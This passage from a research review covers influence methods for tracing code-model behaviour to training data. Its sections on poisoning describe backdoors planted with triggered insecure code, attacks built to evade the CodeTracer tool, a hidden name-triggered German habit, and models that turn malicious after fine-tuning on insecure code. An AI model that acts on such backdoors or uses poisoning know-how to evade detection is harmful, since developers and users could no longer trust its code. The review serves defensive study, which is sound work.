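Scores can be useful without identifying a single cause, as long as removing the top-ranked examples changes the model more than removing others. Zhu and Cangelosi measured how well scores predict the results of retraining on four collections of images. They trained models on 100 random halves of each collection, then checked whether the sum of the scores in each half predicted which models would give higher outputs. The rank correlation was between 0.43 and 0.50, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. The scores therefore partly predict the effect of removing data, but much of the predicted order is wrong. The test also removed half the data at a time, which is a much bigger change than removing one file.

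*DATE-LM* describes a smaller removal, of the 30 training examples that LESS ranked as most responsible for a language model's unsafe answers. In one setting, retraining without these examples made the model safer than retraining without 30 examples chosen by a safety classifier. A classifier judges whether a text is harmful, but some harmful texts may affect the model more than others.

The most extensive evidence for influence scores comes from an experiment on a model's internal parts. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied attention heads, which combine information from different positions in a text. Some of these, called induction heads, continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, they make "B" more likely.

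Chen and colleagues replaced f with a measure of how well a head did its job and used EK-FAC to score the training data. They focused on the period of training when the heads form, in Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters. They then repeated that period after either removing or duplicating the highest-scoring samples, which were at most 10% of the total. They kept everything else the same, including the data order and random seeds.

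Removing these samples slowed the formation of induction heads, and duplicating them sped it up. Changing the same number of random samples had no such effect. The model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text rose and fell with the strength of the induction heads.

The influential samples were often highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX (a typesetting language) and strings of gibberish. Swapping in high-scoring samples from earlier or later in training also worked, as did synthetic text with the same kinds of repetition. The synthetic text raised the head scores by 10% to 16% when Chen and colleagues used patterns found with the smallest model. High scores therefore marked a kind of text, and no individual sample appears to have been essential.

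Removing the high-scoring samples did not prevent the heads from forming either. The heads eventually became about as strong as in the other models, and the induction scores continued to rise even when Chen and colleagues blocked learning from 95% of the samples in the period under study. They conclude that the heads depend on the training data as a whole, while the influential samples mainly affect how quickly the heads form. If a coding habit develops in the same way, removing the tenth of the corpus that contributes most to it could delay the habit without preventing it.

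## Influence methods tried on models of code

Debugging a code model, in the strict sense, means starting from a particular failure and looking for training data that, when changed, make the failure go away. Influence scores can also be used to predict how a dataset will affect a model's average performance, or to flag inputs that are unusual for the model. Most published experiments on code use the scores for these other purposes, and some of the earliest did not involve models that write code.

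### Finding wrong labels

Dau, Nguyen-Duc and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Using Data-Influence Methods to Detect Noisy Samples in Source Code Corpora*, used influence scores to clean the training data of code classifiers, which assign each program to a class, such as the task it solves. Mislabeled programs in the training data should make a classifier worse at classifying other programs, and Dau and colleagues searched for them in four steps.

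1. Train the classifier on all the data, including the wrong labels.
2. Choose validation programs that it classifies correctly and with high confidence.
3. For each training program, add up its influence on the loss for the chosen programs, using either influence functions or TracIn.
4. Remove the k% of training programs with the most harmful scores, and train again from scratch.

To measure how well the scores find wrong labels, the researchers gave random labels to a tenth of the programs in each class of POJ-104, a collection of 52,000 C programs for 104 tasks. They tested two models: ASTNN, a small network that works on a program's syntax tree, and CodeBERT, a language model pre-trained on code. The table gives the percentage of the selected programs that had a wrong label.

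| Model | Method | k = 1% | k = 5% | k = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTNN | Influence function | 94.2 | 84.9 | 59.7 |
| ASTNN | TracIn | 91.1 | 80.0 | 56.0 |
| CodeBERT | Influence function | 64.2 | 31.5 | 14.9 |
| CodeBERT | TracIn | 72.4 | 49.3 | 35.4 |

Influence functions did little better than chance on CodeBERT when k was 10%, since a random selection would contain about 10% wrong labels. This is discouraging because CodeBERT is the closer of the two to a modern code model.

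The retraining test used Devign, a set of 21,854 C functions that security experts had labelled as vulnerable or not. Removing the 1% of functions scored as most harmful raised CodeBERT's accuracy from 62.91% to 63.31% with influence functions and to 63.40% with TracIn. Removing a random 1% lowered it to 61.73%. Both methods therefore did more than 1.5 points better than random removal, but most of that gap comes from the drop after random removal. A drop of over a point from removing 1% of the data at random is odd, and some of the difference may be chance. Dau and colleagues also chose 1% because it gave the best result, which favours their method.

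A year later, *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2023), by some of the same researchers, explained part of the instability. They found that the gradients of two examples from different classes are almost perpendicular, so one example has hardly any influence on the other, and any influence it does have is as likely to be positive as negative. A mislabelled example reliably harms only correctly labelled examples of its true class.

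Adding up the influence on all classes can hide this harm. Suppose a sorting program has the wrong label. Its average influence on correctly labelled sorting programs is −8, and its influence on each of the other 103 classes is random, typically about 1 in size. The random influences add up to roughly 10 (the square root of 103), positive or negative, which is enough to cancel the −8. Nguyen and colleagues therefore average the influence separately for each class and keep only the lowest average. In the example, −8 stands out because the lowest of 103 such random values is usually around −2.5. This doesn't require knowing the true class in advance.

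They tested this on several text datasets and on BigCloneBench, a collection of code fragments for detecting copied code, again after changing labels at random. They report that on all the datasets, the change made most of the influence methods more accurate and more stable, but did not help the one that scales all gradients to the same length. Mislabelled examples tend to have large gradients, and scaling discards that information.

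Both papers detect bad training data for classifiers, and neither traces a mistake in generated code. A model that writes code picks each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, not from a short list of classes, and no label marks a training file as wrong. Still, the finding about unrelated classes is a reason to measure a suspect file's influence on the faulty line itself rather than on a large mixture of programs, where the measurement may be mostly noise.

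### Tracing coding ability to fine-tuning examples

Work on models that generate code has mostly tried to explain what they do well. Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, asked which fine-tuning examples make a model better at mathematics and programming. As a proxy for accuracy, they used the average log-probability of 100 answers the model had got right. They estimated each example's influence on this average with EK-FAC, leaving out the attention layers and truncating examples to 4,096 tokens.

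They applied this method, called Infra, to two models. The first was Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on about 100,000 mathematics examples and 75,000 code examples with short answers. Python examples had the highest average influence on short Python problems, but mathematics examples also helped, especially those that were difficult or written in symbols. The second was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned on 17,000 problems with long worked solutions from the model DeepSeek-R1. For this model, hard mathematics problems helped with both mathematics and code, while easy code problems helped most with code.

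Kou and colleagues suggest that easy code problems teach the basic structure and syntax of programs more clearly, while mathematics problems teach the logic. They tested the practical implication by replacing easy mathematics problems with harder ones and hard code problems with easier ones, keeping the total at 17,000. They also made the opposite changes and retrained models of two sizes on each version. The table gives the percentage of problems the models solved on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

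| Fine-tuning data | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| Original mixture | 33.8 | 45.3 |
| Harder mathematics, easier code | 35.3 | 45.5 |
| Easier mathematics, harder code | 30.0 | 43.8 |

The benchmark had 400 problems, so the recommended mixture raised the number solved by about six for the smaller model and less than one for the larger. The opposite mixture lowered it by about 15 and six. All four changes were in the predicted direction, but the larger model's gain is too small to mean much. Because Kou and colleagues changed both subjects at once and drew new examples from a larger dataset, the results don't show whether easier code problems alone would help.

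Infra can also score parts of an example. To score a sentence, Kou and colleagues compared the example's influence with and without it. Passages that search for another approach after the worked solution has reached a correct answer had a positive influence, although earlier research had treated them as wasted effort. When GPT-4o cut these passages from all the training solutions, the retrained 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench fell from 33.8% to 32.0%. This test is cleaner than changing the mixture because it only removes material.

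Infra scores single tokens using each token's own term in the gradient. In mathematics solutions, the most influential tokens included connecting words such as "Wait" and "Therefore". In code solutions, they were mainly headings, the markers around code blocks, and pieces of syntax such as function definitions. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that gradients respond strongly to the format of an answer. Some of the influence attributed to code may come from practice in laying out a solution.

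Infra explains aggregate performance. Its target contains only correct answers, and Kou and colleagues analyzed only the training examples with positive scores, meaning those that make the correct answers more likely. Someone investigating a bug would need to use the faulty code as the target instead. The token scores could then show which line of a training file contributes most to the bug.

### Choosing code for pre-training

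Pre-training data are harder to score because there are so many more of them. Xing, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection*, did without the influence formula and measured the effect of a single training step. They first trained a model with about a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of code. They then gave each candidate file x the score

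score of x = loss before the step − loss after one training step on x,

where the loss is the model's loss on reference solutions to a set of programming problems. A positive score means that training on x made the reference solutions more likely.

They scored 20,000 files that the model had not seen, 2,000 in each of ten languages, and continued training the model on either the top half or the bottom half. In five repetitions, the top half gave better results on most of the seven programming tasks. The scores therefore contain some information about which files are useful, but the experiment doesn't show how much better the top half is than a random half, because it had no random group. The selection was also tailored to the final tests, because the problems used for scoring came from the same benchmarks.

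Xing and colleagues used the loss because running programs for every candidate file would have meant executing billions of them. To justify this choice, they compared the loss with test results at 20 points during training and found rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.96, depending on the task. But a model improves at nearly everything during training, and the ordinary training loss also correlated with those results, at 0.72 to 0.91. Agreement over a whole training run is therefore weak evidence that a tiny change in loss after one step predicts whether more programs will work.

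They also found that the usefulness of a file depended heavily on the task. Files' scores for the same set of problems in Python, Java and C++ had correlations above 0.5 with each other, but their correlations with scores for a set of data-science problems were negative, as low as −0.38. A file that helps with one kind of program may therefore harm another, and deleting it to fix a bug could make the model worse at other tasks. On average, C++ files were no more helpful for C++ problems than files in other languages, but their scores varied more widely, and they included both the most useful and the most harmful files.

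The scores also changed during training. Scores calculated after 100 billion tokens had a correlation of 0.69 with those calculated after 80 billion, but only 0.26 with those calculated after 20 billion. An influence function uses only the finished model, so its score for a file used early in training could be wrong. TracIn uses several checkpoints, which should help if the developer has kept them.

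Two common ways of selecting good code, measuring perplexity and asking a language model (here GPT-4o) to rate a file's educational value, did not pick out the files with high scores. To avoid the computation needed to score every file, Xing and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a smaller language model, to predict the scores from a file's text, but the correlation with the real scores never rose much above 0.16. Using the predictions to choose 100 billion tokens of training data gave results no better than random selection. Kachler and colleagues had more success with Influcoder on chat data, although their encoder approximated a different quantity, the similarity between gradients.

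Without such a substitute, the method needs a separate training step and evaluation for every file. Scoring DeepSeek-Coder's 603 million files would take about 30,000 times as many steps as this experiment. The method predicts how training on a file next would affect the model, which helps in choosing data but doesn't show where an existing bug came from.

### Detecting contaminated batches of prompts

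*Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (Quinzan, Munir and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to incoming prompts. Its method, CodeSIFT, tests whether a batch contains prompts that lead a model to write insecure code without openly asking for it, for example by describing a login page without a necessary check.

For each prompt, the model writes 25 answers. CodeSIFT scores each answer by the size of the vector H⁻¹∇L(answer), which estimates how far the parameters would move if training gave that answer a little extra weight. The influence formula would also multiply this vector by the gradient of a target f, but CodeSIFT has no target. Its score measures how poorly an answer fits what the model has learned. A statistical test then compares the average score of the batch with the average for a set of harmless prompts.

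Calculating H properly requires the training corpus. Quinzan and colleagues did not assume access to it, so they estimated H from 100 random samples of The Stack v2. They argue that the resulting errors affect both sets of prompts alike and so cancel out in the comparison. This argument fails if the errors depend on whether a prompt is malicious.

CodeSIFT was tested on three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, using 400 malicious and 400 harmless Python tasks. Half of the malicious tasks involved authentication and access control, and the other half involved cloud infrastructure and network protocols. For authentication, CodeSIFT separated contaminated batches from clean ones almost perfectly when 40% to 50% of the prompts were malicious. At the lowest share of malicious prompts tested, its AUROC was between about 0.6 and 0.85. Infrastructure tasks were harder, and its highest AUROC on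 them was between 0.88 and 0.98, depending on the model. Scanners that looked for known flaws in the generated code gave inconsistent results. One of them, Bandit, came close to CodeSIFT on DeepSeek-Coder but stayed near chance on the other two models.

CodeSIFT's results might partly reflect the length of the answers. The loss in the formula is a sum over tokens, so longer answers can produce larger scores. Quinzan and colleagues matched the two sets of prompts by subject, but they do not report matching the answers by length, so the malicious prompts may have produced longer programs.

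CodeSIFT also assumes that insecure code is unusual for the model. This assumption fails for a mistake as common as the unchecked `malloc`, where CodeSIFT, like self-influence, would tend to flag the safe code. It may work well for rare mistakes, but it only detects bad inputs and does not connect them, or the code they produce, to any training file.

### From a failed test to retraining

A full debugging study would begin with programs that fail a unit test or that a scanner flags as vulnerable. The researchers would score training examples by their influence on that failure, remove or correct the top-ranked ones, and retrain to see whether the failure became less common. A brief search of preprints found no study that does all of this with influence scores, though one may exist. The tracing method in *Beware What You Autocomplete* starts from insecure completions, but it looks for planted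 examples and uses no gradients.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on several datasets, including one in which half of the examples contained security vulnerabilities. Like the models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code, these models gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Kowal and colleagues ranked the training examples by influence, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained the models. The models' answers became substantially less malicious in every setting, as rated by another language model. Training on only the most influential examples made the answers more malicious.

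Influence scores for a single answer are often highest for training examples that share its wording. Kowal and colleagues instead targeted a direction in the model's internal activations that represents a trait such as "evil", so any example that strengthens the trait can score highly, whatever its wording. They also tried measuring how strongly each training example activates that direction. This worked about as well in many settings and took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, against 1,161 seconds for influence functions. An investigator could try the same with a direction for, say, unchecked input, and would not have to choose one faulty program as the target. But Kowal and colleagues traced malicious and flattering answers, and it is an open question whether a specific coding mistake has such a direction.

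Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, studied the same link between insecure code and hostile answers. They took 6,000 insecure examples from Betley and colleagues' data and 6,000 closely matched secure ones, and compared their gradients with those of hostile answers from fine-tuned models. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time on a version of Mistral, but only 60.4% of the time on a version of Qwen, where chance would give 50%. Gradients can evidently reveal a connection that is invisible in the text, but how well they do so varies greatly between models.

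That comparison involved no retraining. In a separate experiment, Reddy and colleagues retrained models after removing the 20% of a general fine-tuning dataset whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. This reduced the success rate of an automated attack on the models' safety training by up to 22%. The removed data included ordinary coding tasks and records of failed tool use, which a filter for harmful content would have been unlikely to flag.

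Many studies connect faulty training code with faulty output in other ways. He and colleagues count 14 papers that associate incorrect, incomplete or obsolete training examples with incorrect generated code, and ten that associate vulnerable examples with insecure code. The strength of the evidence varies. In one paper on maintainability, the researchers measured poor structure in generated programs and proposed uncurated public code as the explanation, but did not test it.

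### How code helps and hinders tracing

The automatic checks that make faulty code easy to repair would also help with such a study. Kowal et al. and Reddy et al. both had to rely on a language model to judge which answers were harmful. With code, a test suite can sort thousands of programs into passes and failures with little effort. It can also confirm that a small change fixes a failing program, which gives the investigator the failing and fixed versions needed for a contrasting attribution target.

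Test results are too coarse to measure the influence of a single file. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time, and removing one file would raise this to 30.1%. Even if the investigator ran 420,000 programs from each version of the model, the sampling error would still be about as large as the difference. Log-probabilities avoid this problem because the investigator can compute them without sampling any programs. It is therefore sensible to rank the files using log-probabilities and use tests to check the result of removing a large group of them.

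Log-probabilities can also mislead, because a single token can decide whether a program is correct. Kou and colleagues and Xing and colleagues both used targets that combine all the tokens of a solution. Suppose a correct solution has 100 tokens, one of which is the operator `<=`. Training on a file lowers the loss by 0.01 on each of the other 99 tokens and raises it by 0.5 on the operator. The total loss falls by 0.49, so the file counts as helpful. But if the probability of the correct operator was 0.90 before, it is now about 0.55, and the model will get the program wrong far more often. In prose, a slightly worse choice of one word rarely matters as much.

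Copied code also complicates the ranking. Programmers often fork a project, which means they copy all of it and develop the copy separately. Exact copies of a file have identical gradients and therefore identical scores. If 40 forks contain the same faulty file, its copies may take all of the top 40 places, so the investigator has to group copies before ranking.

Forks can also have opposite effects on the model. If one programmer corrects `<` to `<=` in their fork and the others don't, training on the corrected copy makes the bug less likely, while training on the rest makes it more likely. Because the files are otherwise the same, a tool that groups code by similarity would put them together, and deleting the group would remove the correction along with the bug. Correcting the line in every faulty copy and retraining on the result would be better.

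## Tracing deliberately planted flaws

Nobody knows in advance which training files are responsible for an ordinary bug, so it is hard to tell whether an attribution method has found the right ones. In poisoning experiments, researchers avoid this problem by planting examples of unsafe code in the training data and training a model on the result. They can then count how many of the planted examples a method finds and how many other files it wrongly flags.

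Many poisoned examples pair unsafe code with a trigger, some feature of the surrounding text. If the attack works, the model has a backdoor, meaning it writes the unsafe code when the trigger appears and behaves normally otherwise. Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the developer may hear about the backdoor only from a user. The 2024 review *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* describes a laboratory study in which programmers using a poisoned model were more likely to introduce insecure code.

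A method that finds planted examples may be responding to how unusual they look, so how much such a test proves depends on the rest of the corpus. When Yu and colleagues mixed their invented facts with documents that copied the form of the test questions but were irrelevant to the answers, TRAK found almost none of the right documents. *DATE-LM* reports a similar problem with fewer than 100 unsafe examples hidden among 10,000 harmless conversations. Attribution methods did substantially worse when the harmless conversations included safe replies to harmful requests, which look much like the unsafe examples.

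### Looking for planted code before anything goes wrong

The obvious defence is to scan the training data before using it. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, tested this on about 1,200 Python examples, each pairing a task description with code that performs the task. The planted examples had no trigger and gave insecure code for ordinary tasks.

The scanner Semgrep found 35 of the 60 planted examples. It also flagged 80 clean examples, so only 30% of the examples it flagged were planted. A method that looks for unusual patterns in a model's internal representations did worse. On the model where it worked best, it found 28% of the planted examples, and only 14% of the examples it flagged were planted.

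Semgrep has to look for every kind of vulnerability at once. A report of an actual failure narrows the search to one.

### From a report to a list of suspects

In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues present CodeTracer, a tool for companies that have fine-tuned a code model and kept the fine-tuning data. The tool starts from a single bad completion.

1. A user reports the prompt and the unsafe code that the model wrote.
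2. A separate language model, GPT-4.1, turns the report into a "fingerprint". This is a structured description that names the type of vulnerability, gives the general form of the unsafe code, explains why it is dangerous and lists other ways of writing it. It also includes the unsafe snippet itself.
3. An encoder turns the snippet into a vector and does the same for each function in each training file. A file's score is the similarity of its closest function. The 500 files with the highest scores become the candidates.
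4. GPT-4.1 compares each candidate with the fingerprint and decides whether the two express the same unsafe behaviour, ignoring differences in names and layout. CodeTracer flags every file for which the answer is yes.

Scoring each function separately matters because the unsafe part may be a few lines of a long file, and a single vector for the whole file would mostly represent the other lines. Pan and colleagues had the same problem with long harmful answers.

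CodeTracer also needed the fingerprint and the final comparison. Without the fingerprint, it missed between 31% and 51% of the planted files, depending on the attack. When an automatic grouping of the similarity scores replaced GPT-4.1's decisions, it missed between 40% and 85%. Similarity search produces a usable list of candidates here, but it can't reliably identify the planted files among them.

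### Twenty files among 80,000

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned CodeGen, an older code model from Salesforce, on 80,000 clean Python files from GitHub plus the planted files. They tried eight published attacks. Seven planted 20 files each, and the eighth planted 140. They used each attack to target three unsafe behaviours, one at a time, which gives 24 combinations. The table shows the range across the eight attacks for each behaviour.

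| Unsafe behaviour | Planted files missed | Clean files flagged | Attack success before removal | Attack success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a web page from unchecked input | 0–3% | 26–52 | 17–72% | 0–2% |
| Connecting to a server without verifying its identity | 0–2% | 25–72 | 23–89% | 0–3% |
| Opening a service to every network | 0–2% | 28–69 | 23–85% | 0–2% |

Attack success is the share of the attacker's chosen prompts for which the model writes the unsafe code. The last column shows attack success after removing the files CodeTracer flagged and retraining the model. Most work on code models doesn't include this kind of retraining test.

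The ten methods that Gao and colleagues used for comparison missed between 17% and 100% of the planted files, and removing the files they flagged usually left the attack working. Because these methods also removed some clean files, they serve as a rough control, and their results suggest that the improvement came from removing the planted files in particular. The individual figures are noisy. In one case, attack success rose from 85% to 93% after removal of the files that one competing method had flagged. But the fall to 3% or less in all 24 combinations is too consistent to be noise.

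Tracing one completion cost $0.33 and took 47 seconds, similar to the other methods. Five other language models did roughly as well as GPT-4.1, missing at most 4% of the planted files. Gao and colleagues also designed two attacks to defeat CodeTracer, which missed 5% of the planted files under one and 2% under the other.

### How many of the flagged files were guilty

The paper gives CodeTracer's false-positive rate as 0.00 in every test where it prints a rounded figure. This is less impressive than it looks, because the rate divides the number of clean files flagged by all 80,000 clean files. Someone who has to act on the list needs to know its precision, which is the share of flagged files that were planted:

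precision = planted files flagged / (planted files flagged + clean files flagged)

In one of the tests on web pages, CodeTracer found an average of 19.8 of the 20 planted files (99%) over repeated runs and flagged 40 clean ones. The false-positive rate was 40/80,000, or 0.05%. The precision was 19.8/59.8, or 33%, so about two thirds of the flagged files were clean.

Precision was between 22% and 44% for all the attacks with 20 planted files, and between 72% and 83% for the attack with 140. CodeTracer flagged about as many clean files in the larger attack as in the smaller ones, but there were seven times as many planted files to find.

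The false-positive rate was bound to be low because GPT-4.1 judged only 500 files, of which about 480 were clean. Even if it had flagged every file, the rate would have been only 480/80,000, or 0.6%. It wrongly flagged 40 of the roughly 480 clean files it compared with the fingerprint, or about 8%, which is a better measure of its judgement.

Overall accuracy is even less useful, as Improta also warns. In the same test, CodeTracer classified 79,980 of the 80,020 files correctly. One competing method missed 86% of the planted files but classified 79,988 correctly, because it flagged fewer clean files. A program that flagged nothing would have classified 80,000 correctly, more than either method.

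A third of the flagged files were planted, compared with one in 4,000 across the corpus, and a person can check all 60 in an afternoon. A company that only wants to repair the model could skip the check and delete them all, since losing 40 good files out of 80,000 is unlikely to do much harm. The errors matter much more if the company wants to know who attacked it, because most of the flagged files came from programmers who had nothing to do with the attack.

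Some of the 40 may have been flagged for good reason. The researchers count any file they didn't plant as clean, but GPT-4.1 had to decide whether a file shows the same unsafe behaviour, and ordinary programmers write insecure code too. A file in which a programmer unintentionally wrote the same flaw may have contributed slightly to the model's behaviour. Neither the list of planted files nor the retraining test, which removed all the flagged files together, can show whether this happened.

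The results are harder to interpret for a larger corpus. When Gao and colleagues raised the number of clean files to 8 million and planted the usual number of files, CodeTracer missed at most 2% of the planted ones. They report false positives only as a rate, which was again 0.00. If the list of candidates still had 500 files, 480 false positives would be only 0.006% of the corpus, which rounds to a rate of 0.00. The precision could therefore have been anywhere from about 4% to 100%.

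The low share of misses is also surprising. In the smaller corpus, shortening the list from 500 to 250 files raised the share of missed files from at most 3% to between 5% and 9%, so some planted files must have ranked below more than 200 clean ones. With a hundred times as many clean files of the same kind, these planted files should have ranked far below the top 500. Perhaps the additional files were less similar to the planted ones, or the list of candidates was longer in this test.

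### The missing link to the model

CodeTracer uses only the report and the training data, not the model under investigation, so it would return the same list of files even if the model had been trained on something else. As with the similar comparison proposed for DataTrust, only the later removal test shows that the flagged files caused the failure.

This also makes false reports a problem, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They assume that users report honestly, but someone who invents a bad completion could cast suspicion on any file that contains similar code. They suggest having a person review the reports. The company could also run the reported prompt through the model several times to see whether the unsafe code appears, although a rare completion can be hard to reproduce.

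One experiment leaves open whether CodeTracer can distinguish the files that caused a completion from files that merely resemble them. Four attacks planted files with the same vulnerability, but only one attack was responsible for the reported completion. CodeTracer missed at most 2% of the responsible files, and its false-positive rate was again 0.00. But if each attack planted the usual 20 files, wrongly flagging all 60 files from the other three would have added less than 0.1 percentage points to that rate, which could still have rounded to 0.00.

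The comparison with ten other methods was also easy to win. Six were built to find which part of a prompt or which retrieved document an output relied on, and three to find which agent or step caused a failure in a multi-agent system. Only Poison Forensics, which groups training files by their estimated influence on the model, was designed to trace poisoned training data. It missed between 17% and 89% of the planted files.

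Gao and colleagues left out gradient-based methods, arguing that companies don't store the gradients from training. That rules out methods that need a record of each training step, but influence functions and simpler gradient comparisons can compute new gradients from the finished model and the training data, both of which the company in this scenario has. At the speed Kachler and colleagues measured for GradSim, scoring 80,000 examples of similar length would take about three hours. This is much slower than CodeTracer, but practical after a serious incident. Gradient methods also use the model itself, so it would be worth testing whether they can narrow down CodeTracer's list of 60.

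### Planted flaws and ordinary bugs

CodeTracer relies on the assumption that unsafe output comes from training examples with the same unsafe behaviour. This is reasonable for the attacks in the experiment, which teach a model to write unsafe code by showing it unsafe code. It doesn't hold for training data in general, as the hostile answers from Betley and colleagues' models showed.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained a German word. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 number lists to the training data, written for other users without the German instruction, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned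 Michael and never if it mentioned another name. More training on the 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect.

The proposed explanation is that a model trained only on Michael's lists has no data showing whether the German habit belongs to the name or to number lists in general. The other lists provide that contrast. An image classifier with mislabelled digits showed much the same effect, so it is not limited to language models.

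If someone reported one of the German answers, searching the training data for the same behaviour would find nothing, because the lists contain only numbers. Removing either the 5,000 planted lists or the 100,000 clean ones would have prevented the behaviour, so the planted examples are not always a full account of the cause, which complicates treating them as the known right answer. Clarke and colleagues did not test code completion, and it is unclear how often anything similar happens there.

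Ordinary training on code can, without any attacker, produce flaws that resemble backdoors. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched for variable or function names that would push models trained on clean data towards a particular answer. In a test of vulnerability detection, adding such a name switched CodeBERT to that answer for 37.7% of programs and UniXcoder for 68.1%.

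In code search and summarisation, they traced the effect partly to biases in the training data. Every name they examined contained at least one word, such as `filename`, that appeared unusually often with the chosen answer. Removing this word weakened the effect much more than removing other words. Such a correlation presumably comes from many unremarkable files, none of which would contain unsafe behaviour for GPT-4.1 to recognise.

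Existing defences against planted examples did not reliably remove these flaws. One defence, which discards training examples with unusual internal representations, reduced the success rate on CodeBERT from 37.7% to 23.6%, but on another model, CodeT5, the rate rose from 6.4% to 11.9%. Adjusting the finished model to unlearn the effect worked better, reducing CodeBERT's rate to 1.9%, and did not require finding the responsible data. The tests did not include CodeTracer.

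Planted flaws also differ from common habits in how many files are involved. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed plants few files, so a list of 500 candidates can hold all of them. The unchecked `malloc` is so widespread that the same list would hold only a small share of the files containing it, and a model trained without those files would still learn the habit from the rest.

Of ordinary bugs, CodeTracer would probably work best on those that resemble an attack, such as a wrong call that the model learned from three files about an obscure library. The files would contain the same mistake as the completion and would be few enough to remove. Gao and colleagues set aside failures that did not come from poisoning, so this is a guess. Researchers could test it by planting a few files with an ordinary mistake and no trigger among others that use the library correctly.

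## Causes larger than one example: data sources, rewards and missing data

Ordinary failures can rarely be traced to a handful of files, although an attacker can teach a model to write unsafe code by planting only 20. Some failures come from one kind of flawed code that appears in hundreds of thousands of files. Others come from a reward that happened to favour the mistake, or from a corpus with no example of the correct approach.

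### Measuring a group of examples

The definition of influence extends easily from one example to a group of examples, G:

influence of G = f(model trained on D) − f(model trained on D without G)

Adding up the scores of a group's individual examples can give a very different result from measuring the whole group, as in the toy corpus of safe and unsafe calls. Measuring the whole group avoids this error and takes far fewer training runs than testing each example separately. A corpus with ten sources needs eleven runs, one on all the data and one leaving out each source in turn, plus repeats to average out chance.

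Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *DEBUGLM* that developers usually respond to a problem by auditing, reweighting, isolating or removing a dataset or part of one, so they argue that a diagnosis should name a dataset. They also doubt that removing a few flagged examples would erase a habit that a model learned from the whole dataset.

Grouping training files by source can hide the cause of a failure when several sources contain the same flaw. Suppose a model makes a certain mistake in 40% of its programs, and two of its training sources contain that mistake. Training without the first source lowers the rate to 38%, without the second to 37%, and without both to 4%. A developer who removed one source at a time would conclude that neither mattered much. Grouping the files by the flaw they contain would avoid this error, if a tool can recognise the flaw.

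### Removing a class of flawed functions

In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) grouped code by flaw. They ran the scanner Semgrep, with 686 rules, on 4.4 million Python functions that had written descriptions, taken from The Stack, the predecessor of The Stack v2. Semgrep flagged 219,723 functions (4.98%) for problems with security, correctness, maintainability or good practice, and found syntax errors in another 37,253 (0.84%).

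Improta and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the 1.3-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder on all the functions, and a second copy on the functions left after removing both groups. They asked each model for the same 551,641 functions, and also ran the models on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems with tests. Xia and Alalfi had used much the same design, but with only five test requests.

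| Result | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on all functions | Fine-tuned on cleaned functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions flagged by Semgrep | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Functions with syntax errors | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| HumanEval problems solved | 39% | 51% | 50% |

Cleaning cut the share of flagged functions by more than half without significantly changing the HumanEval score. The researchers didn't need to find out which of the 219,723 functions caused which mistake. The flagged share also fell well below that of the original model, whose pre-training data they had not changed. Fine-tuning on clean code can apparently weaken tendencies learned in pre-training, even when nobody knows which pre-training data they came from.

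The size of the effect depended on the kind of problem. Improta and colleagues report the total number of issues and the share of each kind, which together give approximate counts.

| Kind of issue | Fine-tuned on all functions | Fine-tuned on cleaned functions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | 47,900 | 13,800 | −71% |
| Good practice | 18,400 | 4,600 | −75% |
| Security | 5,000 | 2,800 | −45% |
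| Correctness | 1,900 | 1,300 | −32% |

Most of the improvement was therefore in issues such as useless `if` statements. Security issues fell by a little under half, and some of those were debatable. In one example, the models had to write a function that hashes a vehicle's listing number. The first model used MD5, which Semgrep flags as broken cryptography, and the second used the safer SHA-256. Nothing in the request suggests that the hash had to protect anything.

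Some mistakes were common in the output but rare in the training data, so a model can evidently add mistakes of its own to those it copies. The model trained on all the functions often left out the parentheses that make Python call a method, or wrote an `if` statement whose two branches did the same thing, both of which programmers seldom do. Maintainability issues made up 65% of the issues in its output, while only about 20% of the flagged training functions had such an issue.

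Syntax errors were more than eight times as common in the output as in the training data, and removing the invalid examples barely lowered the rate. An investigator could find training files with missing brackets, but those files would explain few of the errors.

The researchers used Semgrep both to select the functions to remove and to evaluate the output, so the experiment can't show what happened to flaws that Semgrep misses. When they checked 400 of its reports by hand, 97.75% were correct, so false alarms are a minor concern. The experiment is also limited because they trained each model only once and used versions saved at different points in training. For each model, they chose the version with the lowest validation loss, which came after 80% of training on the full data and at the end of training on the cleaned data.

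Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, cleaned the data with one kind of check and measured the result with another. He and colleagues single out this pre-training experiment as controlled. Fujii's team continued pre-training Llama-3.1-8B for about 50 billion tokens, of which 16% were code, and changed only the code between runs. They chose this model partly because a stronger one would have had little room to improve, making the effect of the data hard to see.

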